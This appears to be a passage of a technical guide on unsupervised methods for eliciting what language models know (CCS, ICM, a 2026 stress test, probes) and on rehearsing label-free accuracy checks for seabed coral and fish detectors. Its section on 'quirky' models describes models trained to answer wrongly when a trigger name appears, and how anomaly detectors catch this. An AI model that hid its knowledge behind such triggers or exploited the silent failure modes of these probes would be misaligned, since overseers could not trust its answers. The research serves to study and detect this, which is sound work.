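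1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average over all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself.
3. Train a linear probe that turns the activations into a probability that the version is true. Call the two probabilities *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No".
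4. Take the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ as the probability that the answer is "Yes".

The probe minimises the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities sum to 1. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0, so it stops the probe from giving 50% to everything. With *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while setting both to 0.5 gives 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

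CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across ten datasets and five older language models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS stayed above 80%.

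The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the labels and kept the better one, although they describe how one could in principle choose without labels. A more basic problem is that other features have the same structure as truth. If a specialist would accept exactly one of the two versions of each question, a probe for "a specialist would accept this" can reach zero loss.

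### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a whole set of labels that fit together. For a set *D* of examples *xᵢ* with proposed labels *yᵢ*, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

Each term in the sum measures how well the model can predict one label after seeing all the other examples with their labels. Wen and colleagues call this mutual predictability. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem that are both labelled "true", and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search proceeds step by step:

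1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger falls and later in the search.
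5. Repeat, and then use the finished labels to fine-tune the model or as examples in its prompt.

Suppose there are four claims, and the model can predict each one's correct true-or-false label with 90% confidence from the other three. The sum is then 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. For a haphazard labelling that the model can predict with only 60% confidence, the sum is −2.04, so the search selects the correct labels. But if the model could predict with 92% confidence whether a specialist would find each claim convincing, the sum would be −0.33, and the search would select those labels over the correct ones.

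*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates mutual predictability to a similar sum in which the model predicts each label only from the earlier ones. That sum measures the probability the model assigns to the whole set of labels. The two sums are approximately equal when there are many examples and each adds little to the rest. ICM therefore finds roughly the set of labels that the model rates most probable for the data, which may not be the correct one.

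On standard tasks, ICM was usually close to correct. The table compares accuracy after using ICM's labels, after using outside labels, and with a CCS probe.

| Task | ICM | Outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 53.0% |
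| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | – |

The last task is closest to the situation considered here, because people were right only about 60% of the time. ICM's labels were far more accurate, which the researchers could confirm because the bloggers had stated their gender.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 comparisons between responses with ICM and used the labels to train a reward model, which scores responses during further training. The assistant's average score matched that of an assistant trained with Anthropic's own human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model assigned these scores, so they don't establish that the responses were correct.

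The team also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun and created pairs of poems in which only one did. The instructions were only to say which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's judgments of poem quality do not depend on whether a poem mentions the sun. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can elicit a concept only if it is "salient", or prominent, to the model.

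Other training methods also replace labels with a model's own outputs. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training language models on few labels, supports several of them. One rewards a model for matching its most common answer, the approach that collapsed in the self-training experiments described earlier.

### The 2026 stress test

In the sun poems example, the intended concept was not prominent enough. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied the more dangerous case in which another feature is more prominent than truth. They argue that earlier tests were too easy because the datasets usually had no such feature, contained equal numbers of true and false statements, and included only questions that the model could answer.

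In their setup, a method may use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one, and a pretrained model with no further training. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for most tests and the 70-billion-parameter version for unanswerable claims. The model had to judge each statement without step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | How it judges statements | Labels used |
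|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | Compares the model's probabilities for a positive and a negative answer | None |
| Bootstrapped prompt | Puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt as examples and repeats this several times | None |
| CCS probe | Minimises the CCS loss | None |
| PCA probe | Uses the direction in which the differences between the two versions of a statement vary most | None |
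| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from simple statements about which of two numbers is larger | Easy cases |
| Mixed probe | Minimises the CCS loss and the error on the easy cases together | Easy cases |
| Ensembles | Combine 128 or 256 random or PCA probes, weighted by their agreement or by their performance on easy cases | None or easy cases |

Canavan and colleagues used the bootstrapped prompt in place of ICM because earlier work had found that its labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took far fewer resources to produce. They also tested prompts and probes with correct labels to show what was achievable.

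#### Prominent features other than truth

Each example in the first dataset is a school mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task is to pick the correct one. The researchers added a feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair, so the feature carried no information about which solution was correct.

| Added feature | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
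| The prompt mentions a professor who agrees with the solution | More than 10 points |
| The solution has extra or altered punctuation | Less than 5 points |
| The solution is in the past or future tense | Less than 2 points |

A method that normally scores 80% would lose 10 points if it followed the professor on a third of the problems, since the professor is right half the time. Elicitation is supposed to avoid such deference on tasks that professors can't judge, though deferring to a professor is often sensible outside this test.

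The second dataset contains political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. With a prompt about leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. With a prompt about factual correctness, the answers of all methods except the ensembles of PCA probes still matched the leaning labels better.

The third dataset consists of comments from news sites. The task was to identify sexually explicit comments, but every method except the bootstrapped prompt produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. Canavan and colleagues suggest that these methods mostly pick up whichever feature is most prominent to the model, regardless of the prompt.

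#### Unbalanced data and unanswerable claims

The researchers then varied the share of correct mathematics solutions in the training data. CCS and PCA probes did much worse with only correct solutions than with a balanced set, but did as well or better with only incorrect ones. The second result is surprising because if every solution is wrong, every version that calls a solution true is false, so subtracting the average of those versions should remove the information about truth too. A team that doesn't know what share of its solutions are correct can't tell which case it is in.

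Finally, they mixed the mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. These have no objectively correct label, so a good method should score them near the middle of its scale. The measure was relative confidence, the share of the overall variance in scores that comes from variation among the mathematics solutions:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

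Here *G* stands for the scores of the mathematics solutions, *P* for those of the political claims, and *μ* for their means. The value is close to 1 if all the political claims score near the average for mathematics, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods distinguished right from wrong solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but no method that used no correct labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the means are equal, a value below 60% implies that the political scores varied at least two thirds as much as the mathematical ones. In some cases the low value had a different cause. CCS, for example, partly separated the examples by the dataset they came from, which increases the last term of the denominator.

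#### How far the results reach

Mixed probes and ensembles sometimes did better than the other methods, but none did so reliably across the three challenges. The result for political statements suggests that an ensemble can help because truth may be one of the prominent features but not the most prominent. It is still difficult to give truth enough weight without labels.

The study did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and a professor's remark might have less effect on stronger models that reason before answering. But the researchers gave the probes help that a real user wouldn't have. They chose the network layer where CCS worked best on the original mathematics problems, and they used labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true".

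### Quirky models

In the stress test, a method might have failed because Llama didn't know the answer. The earlier *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) avoided this ambiguity by training models that know the right answers but don't always give them. Research on eliciting latent knowledge tries to recover what a model knows when its output can't be trusted. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight small language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In one dataset, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high, as in 12 + 25 = 47.

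The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured the share of the gap that a probe recovered:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor is the performance of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct labels with Alice. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%. Its AUROC in that test was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Probes on the middle layers worked best, because those on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's errors.

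That probe needed labels for the easy questions. CCS, which is unsupervised, recovered 54% of the gap when trained on the same easy questions. The main advantage of an unsupervised method is that it can also train on unlabeled data, but when CCS was trained on all the data, including Bob's prompts and the hard questions, it recovered only 15%.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag the untrustworthy answers instead of correcting them. They combined the outputs of probes on every layer into a list of numbers *x* for each question, and calculated the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of these lists over Alice's easy questions. The anomaly score of a new question is its Mahalanobis distance,

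$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

which with a single probe is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The best versions of this score distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95, without having seen any prompt with Bob.

The detector probably responded at least partly to the change in how the model answered, and not only to the new name. The name was new in every dataset, yet detection was weaker on three datasets where the models' behaviour hardly differed between Alice and Bob. A real model's errors may be less distinct, because no keyword triggers them. A real model may also never have learned the right answer, whereas the quirky models learned both the correct and the wrong labels.

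### Later work on hidden knowledge

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its activations. The word is an easier target than a judgement about research, because anyone can recognise it once it is found. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal the model's latent knowledge, instead of using an external probe.

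The most relevant recent work is on probes that fail when a question is reworded. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on activations recorded after the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" Its AUROC was 0.815 on that question but 0.650 when they asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" They suspected that the model's judgement was unchanged and the probe was picking up how the model had to express it.

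To separate the two, they gave a model the same input with different instructions, such as answering "Yes" or "A", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. These differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically about eight. With those directions as the columns of a matrix *E*, the corrected probe is

$$(I-EE^\top)\,w,$$

where *w* is the original probe. The formula removes the part of *w* that lies along those directions. If *w* is (3, 4) and the second axis represents expression, the result is (3, 0).

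The researchers found the directions without using task labels or the negated question. The correction raised the AUROC on that question from 0.650 to 0.802. The AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.827 for negated questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and from 0.480 to 0.891 for negated questions about whether a response is safe. The pattern also held in models with up to 32 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards.

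This is good evidence that a model's answer can be wrong while a usable judgement remains in its activations. But the original probe still needs labels, so for tasks people cannot judge, it would have to learn from easier cases. The correction also does not remove other wrong features. Both members of a pair contain the same input, so a professor's remark in that input cancels out of the difference and does not enter *E*. A tester could create pairs that differ only in the remark, but would first have to suspect that the remark matters.

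### Why these failures stay silent

Unsupervised elicitation is most useful on tasks where nobody has labels, but without labels nobody can measure its accuracy. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using it to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A method that doesn't work may show no sign of this until it fails catastrophically. People couldn't rely on the CCS loss or ICM score to detect the problem, because a prominent wrong feature can also produce a low loss or a high score.

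Disagreement with experts is ambiguous too. The physicists in Chandra and colleagues' study could redo their calculations and find that the model was right. Without that check, they could not have distinguished a model that had surpassed them from one that was confidently wrong.

Comparing several methods may not help, because they can share a wrong feature. In the stress test, almost all of them relied on political leaning. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same danger in assessments of whether an AI system is safe, where many pieces of evidence may rest on shared assumptions, training data and models. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but an AI system wrongly judged safe may be deployed before anyone discovers the error.

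A team can still look for particular failures. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing elicitation methods on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in real use. A team can also apply the symmetry test described earlier by adding a professor's remark to its own unlabelled cases, first favouring one answer and then the other. If the elicited answers stay the same, the team has ruled out deference to an explicit remark, but the method could still be biased toward arguments that a professor would find convincing.

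## Rehearsing the checks on a seabed survey

Before deployment, a survey team can treat a labelled site as if it were new, run the checks without its labels, and then compare the results with the labels. This may reveal failures that the team would miss at a new site, where it has no labels.

### How much marine models lose at new sites

Such a rehearsal is worthwhile because marine models often do much worse away from their training sites. Graves, Allcock and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the transferability of AI models for cold-water coral detection and classification*, used images from a remotely operated vehicle in UK waters to train a detector to find corals and sort them into six shapes, such as fans and bottlebrushes. They tested it on other images from the same expedition, images the same vehicle took at a seamount near the Canary Islands, and three sets of images from a different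 vehicle off Ireland.

In *ReefNet*, Battach, Felemban and colleagues (2025) gathered about 925,000 labelled points on hard corals from 76 image collections and a Red Sea survey. They tested ten models on new images from the training collections and on seven collections withheld entirely. In *Harmonizing the Deep*, Piccolo, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a fish detector on a pool of datasets and twice left one dataset out for testing.

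The table gives recall, the share of labelled animals that a model found and classified correctly. For hard corals, recall is averaged over all genera, so rare genera count as much as common ones.

| Test | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-water corals, same vehicle at a new location (Graves and colleagues) | 57% | 10% |
| Cold-water corals, different vehicle | 57% | 12% to 30% |
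| Hard corals, best model on familiar collections (Battach and colleagues) | 84% | 43% |
| Hard corals, best model on new collections | 80% | 56% |
| Fish, turbid reef dataset left out (Piccolo and colleagues) | 84% | 55% |
| Fish, seagrass dataset left out | 85% | 70% |

The familiar test covered 39 genera and the new one 33, so the hard coral figures overstate or understate the effect of moving to a new site by an unknown amount. For the test on new collections, the team trained all ten models separately on fewer collections, with the same quality filter for labels. The ranking of the models also changed, and the one that had scored 84% on familiar collections came fifth.

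Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi (2026) show in *How many labels do you need?* how much a model's performance can vary between habitats. They used 39,766 images from 20 habitats on the Great Barrier Reef and tested models on each habitat after training them on the other 19. The models' only task was to detect whether an image contained fish. They were scored by macro F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of a model's detections that are right) and averages the result over the two classes. A perfect score is 1. The best of ten set-ups averaged 0.70, but its scores ranged from 0.23 to 1.00, excluding one habitat that had no empty test images. Retraining with other random seeds changed the average by less than 0.02. The choice of habitat therefore mattered far more than the random seed, and the average is a poor guide to performance on any single habitat.

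### What the studies measured and what they inferred

These tests all measured a fall in accuracy or a difference between sites. Reliance on water colour or background is a common explanation for these results, but none of the tests measured how much the models relied on either.

Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi infer that ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier, relies on background cues such as the colour of the seabed. They base this on how two networks arrange 250 images internally. In ResNet-50, images from the same habitat lay close together whether or not they contained fish. In DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images, the images grouped mainly by whether they contained fish. But a network can contain information about the habitat without using it, and the two networks averaged almost the same score on unseen habitats (0.63 and 0.64).

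They attribute the difficulty of the hardest habitats mainly to class imbalance, which can lower macro F1 even if the model behaves as before. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images with fish and 90% of empty ones. If both kinds are equally common, its macro F1 is 0.90. At a site where only 50 of 1,000 images are empty, it correctly identifies 45 of those but wrongly calls 95 fish images empty. Its F1 for "empty" is then 0.47, and its macro F1 falls to 0.71.

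A change of species was probably part of the cause in the cold-water study. In the UK images, 71% of the unbranched corals belonged to a thick, coiled, orange species. That species was absent at the seamount, where 73% of the unbranched corals were thin, pale and uncoiled. Graves and colleagues also discuss lighting and camera angle but did not test their effect. Piccolo and colleagues blame murky water less than sparse scenes, in which a lone fish has little around it to help identify it. Their reef dataset was both sparse and murky, but recall varied more with the number of fish in an image than with turbidity or blur.

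A clear link between water colour and accuracy can be misleading, because colour can vary with visibility. In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) sorted 18,852 underwater images by their conditions and trained three detectors on a random 70% of them. They scored the detectors by mAP50, which summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. The average score was 17 points higher in clear images than in murky ones, 20 points higher in blue images than in naturally coloured ones, and 15 points higher against complex backgrounds than against simple ones. But 60.1% of the blue images were clear, compared with 9.8% of all images, and almost all the simple backgrounds were in murky images, so visibility could also explain much of the colour and background gaps. The detectors had also trained on every condition, so the gaps show which images are hard but are little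 evidence of how the detectors would perform at unfamiliar sites.

To find out whether a model relies on water colour, a team would have to change only the colour, as in the edits described earlier.

### How far experts disagree about the labels

A rehearsal compares the checks with labels, so it can be no more reliable than those labels. In *Underwater Uncertainty*, Humblot-Renaux, Johansen and colleagues (2024) asked six people to label 3,290 images from Danish waters as sand, stone reef or too poor to judge. All six agreed on only 73.9% of the images, and each pair agreed on between 83% and 91%. The three marine biologists agreed with one another no more than with the three computer vision researchers.

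Reviews of existing labels have found many errors. Experts checked 8,962 labels for Battach and colleagues and judged 73% correct, and the team then removed the least reliable groups. Graves and colleagues reviewed a sample of detections they had counted as false alarms. In the images from the training expedition, 21% of these were real corals the annotators had missed, compared with 5% at the seamount.

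Labels tend to be worst where models also perform poorly. Wille and colleagues compared two rounds of labelling of the same 4,260 images, between which the number of labelled animals rose from 34,433 to 72,982. Images dominated by small animals needed about four times as many corrections per original label as those with large ones, and dark images needed about two and a half times as many as bright ones.

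If the labels are wrong on 10% of images, a model's measured accuracy can be up to 10 points above or below its true accuracy. For example, a model that is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions will appear to be right on 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) if its mistakes are independent of the annotators', and on 80% if it has learned to repeat all of theirs. If a check estimates this model's accuracy at 84%, the estimate is 14 points too high, but the rehearsal would record an error of 18 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

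Scoring only the images on which all annotators agree removes much of this uncertainty, but it also removes many of the hardest images, so a team should report results for both the agreed images and the full set. But label errors don't explain every failure. On images that all six annotators had labelled the same way, the four classifiers tested by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had macro F1 scores of at least 0.99 in random tests. When the researchers held out one survey date at a time, the scores were still at least 0.98 for the September date and at least 0.90 for 7 November, but fell to between 0.51 and 0.71 for 10 November, when the images were dark and cloudy.

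Even when annotators all agree on a species, they may be wrong. Graves and colleagues write that it is often impossible to identify species from images without physical specimens. A rehearsal should therefore use sites with specimens wherever possible. Without specimens, the rehearsal only shows how well the checks predict the model's agreement with annotators.

### Holding out one site at a time

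The marine studies tested models, not label-free checks, but a team can adapt their leave-one-out design:

1. **Define a site.** If several labelled sites share a camera that the new site won't share, hold them out together. Otherwise the rehearsal will be easier than the real task.
2. **Fix the rules.** Write down the accuracy that the survey needs and the settings of each check.
3. **Hide the labels.** Remove one site from the training data and give its labels to someone who will not run the checks.
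4. **Retrain the model** on the remaining sites, with the same procedure as for the final model.
5. **Run every check** on the held-out images and record the results.
6. **Reveal the labels** and compare.
7. **Repeat** for every site.

| Check | Record before revealing the labels | Compare afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model confidence, or agreement between models | Estimated accuracy | How far the estimate was too high or too low |
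| Search for a rival model | Upper limit on the error, and any alarm | Whether the true error exceeded the limit, and whether the alarm was justified |
| Models trained on different features | The disputed images | Accuracy on the undisputed images, and which model was right on the others |
| Edits of a suspected feature | The share of answers that changed | Accuracy on images that break the usual link between feature and species |

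A false alarm is an alarm at a site where the model was accurate enough, and a miss is a site where it wasn't but no alarm went off.

The checks may use the held-out site's images but must not use its labels, even to choose settings, because the team will have only unlabelled images from the real new site. Graves and colleagues raised recall at the seamount from 10% to 17% by using its labels to choose the best model and confidence threshold, which a team at an unlabelled site could not have done.

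Holding out a random share of the images from every site is no substitute for holding out whole sites. Each site's water and seabed would appear in both the training and the test images, and consecutive video frames, which can be nearly identical, could be split between the two.

### Planting a wrong feature

The labelled sites may not include a case in which the model relied on a wrong feature. The team can create one by making the type of seabed predict the species.

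Suppose the survey team has 400 images of each of two species on rock and another 400 of each on sand. It trains one model on 300 images of species A on rock and 300 of species B on sand, so species and seabed are perfectly correlated. It trains a control model on 150 images of each of the four combinations. It then runs both models on the same 400 test images, 100 of each combination, with the labels withheld. A model that uses only the seabed will be right on half of them.

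The team first has to confirm that the model trained with the planted feature learned to rely on it. If that model is right on 52% of the test images and the control on 90%, it has almost certainly learned to use the seabed. If both are right on 90%, it hasn't, and the trial can't show whether the checks would have detected that reliance.

Suppose a confidence-based estimate puts the accuracy of both models at 95%. That is 5 points too high for the control and 43 points too high for the model that relies on the seabed, so a high estimate from this check is no evidence against such reliance. Other checks can fail in the opposite way, by raising an alarm for both models, which means they are responding to something other than the planted feature.

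Checks meant to find the responsible feature need a stricter test. The person who runs them should not know what the team planted, since anyone told to look for the seabed will probably find it. The team should also plant something less obvious, such as a faint tint in every training image of one species, because a check that exposes reliance on rock and sand may still miss a trace of the camera. The team can also repeat the trial with weaker correlations, as Bender and colleagues did with medical scanners, because a check may detect partial reliance and miss complete reliance.

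### Setting the margin from the worst overestimate

In this invented example, a team has rehearsed one accuracy estimate at eight labelled sites. It needs an accuracy of at least 80%.

| Site | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 90% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 90% | −2 |
| C | 83% | 81% | 2 |
| D | 90% | 85% | 5 |
| E | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| F | 84% | 78% | 6 |
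| G | 84% | 70% | 14 |
| H | 87% | 86% | 1 |

The estimate for the new site is 82%. The worst overestimate at the eight sites was 14 points, so the cautious figure is 68%, assuming the new site is no more unusual than those eight. Subtracting the average overestimate of 3 points would give 79%, but that margin would have been too small at sites D, F and G.

Even then, 68% is not a guaranteed minimum. If all nine sites are like random draws from the same pool, each is equally likely to have the largest overestimate, so the chance that the new site does is one in nine, or 11%. Lowering that chance to 5% would take 19 rehearsed sites. These figures are approximate, because each rehearsal used a model trained on seven sites and the final model trains on eight.

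The margin will also be too small if the team rehearses many checks and keeps the one with the smallest worst error, since its small error may just be luck. To allow for this, the team can choose the check using seven sites, record its error at the eighth, and repeat this with each site held out in turn.

The same table can help set an alarm. Accuracy was too low at sites E, F and G. An alarm for estimates below 80% would have caught only E. Raising the threshold to 85% catches all three but also gives a false alarm at C. The new site's estimate of 82% would set off this alarm too. However, three bad sites are very few to learn from. An alarm that missed 63% of bad sites in the long run would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

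### Whether the new site is stranger than the old ones

The rehearsal data can't show that the new site belongs with the other eight. The condition concerns the overestimate at the new site, which depends on its missing labels, and the data contain overestimates only for the old sites. As with the two coral worlds, the model's accuracy on the same new images could be 80% or 40%.

Records of depth, turbidity and substrate (the material of the seabed) can still give reasons to doubt that the earlier results apply to the new site. Suppose the eight sites are between 20 and 60 metres deep and the new one is at 200 metres. It will have less natural light and probably different species, so the 14 points may not apply. If site G had the murkiest water and the new site is murkier still, the overestimate at the new site could easily be larger than at G. Substrate records matter most for a suspected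 wrong feature. If the training images show a species only on rock and the new site is mostly sand, the 43 points from the planted-feature test are a more relevant warning than the 14 from ordinary sites.

A team without turbidity records can measure some conditions from the images. In a preliminary version of their study, also titled *Why Domain Matters* (2026), Wille, Miller and colleagues give formulas that need no labels. Their visibility score is

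$$V=0.35\,T+0.30\,L+0.20\,R+0.15\,F,$$

where *T* and *L* measure the sharpness of edges, *R* the contrast and *F* the amount of fine detail, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. They count an image as murky if *V* is below 0.35 and as clear if it is above 0.65. For colour, they measure how far apart an image's average red, green and blue values are. To get this distance, *D*, one squares the difference between each pair of averages, adds the three squares and takes the square root. An image has a green cast if *D* exceeds 0.6 and the average blue value is less than 0.7 times the green one. With averages of 0.1 for red, 0.6 for green and 0.4 for blue, *D* is 0.62 and the ratio is 0.67, so the image counts as green. The team must rescale the images from the old and new sites in the same way, or the scores won't be comparable.

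A small difference between the new site and the other eight may be due to chance. Even if all nine come from the same pool, the new site's depth has a two in nine chance of being the highest or lowest. With three unrelated records, the new site will lie outside the earlier range on at least one of them 53% of the time. How far outside the range it lies therefore matters more than whether it does. The team should also look at combinations, since a site can have an ordinary depth and an ordinary turbidity that never occurred together before.

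It is just as easy to see a false pattern among the old sites. The site with the worst overestimate has a 58% chance of also being the highest or lowest of the eight on at least one of three unrelated records. Site G was the murkiest, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that murky water caused the error.

A close match on every record is only mildly reassuring. Two sites can have the same depth, turbidity and substrate but different species, and a change like the one among the unbranched corals would not appear in any of these records.

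### What the survey team can do with the result

The team can use the output as it stands if the cautious figure meets its needs, the checks exposed the planted feature, and the records give no reason to think the new site is unusual. In the invented example, the cautious figure of 68% falls short of the required 80%, but it could still be enough for a less demanding purpose, such as choosing where to send the next dive.

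If the checks passed the planted-feature test and the site looks ordinary but the cautious figure is too low, the team can report the result with a wider range. Suppose the model reports a species in 400 of 1,000 images. At 82% accuracy, 180 answers are wrong, so the true number could be anywhere from 220, if all the mistakes are false alarms, to 580, if they are all misses. At 68%, the range is 80 to 720. A team that mainly wants a count should record the error in the count at each rehearsed site, which may give a narrower range because misses and false alarms partly cancel out.

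Withholding the disputed images makes sense if the remaining answers were accurate enough at every rehearsed site and in the planted-feature test. For example, if two models trained on different features agree on 700 of the 1,000 new images, and their shared answers were at least 88% accurate in every trial, the team can publish those 700 answers and list the other 300 images as undecided. It must not count the undecided images as showing no coral. If most of them show sand, the published map will have few answers for sandy areas, and the team should mark these areas as unassessed.

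The team needs physical specimens if the checks missed the planted feature and the new site contains combinations that the training data lack. Specimens are also the best option if the site lies far outside the earlier records, or if even the undisputed answers were unreliable in rehearsal. If nobody can collect specimens, the team should not publish an accuracy figure or draw conclusions that depend on one.

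Collecting specimens at the sites of a few disputed images can show which of two rules is right. Estimating overall accuracy requires a random sample, because the team chose the disputed images for being difficult. With 50 randomly chosen images and an accuracy near 70%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

The new labels can also improve the model. When Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi adapted DINOv2 to three other marine datasets, recall averaged over the classes was 73% with ten labelled images per class, 79% with twenty and 85% with a hundred. A team that retrains this way must set some specimens aside for testing. Before retraining, it should also check the original estimate of 82% against the new labels, so that it can add the new site to the rehearsal as the ninth and see whether a margin of 14 points was enough.
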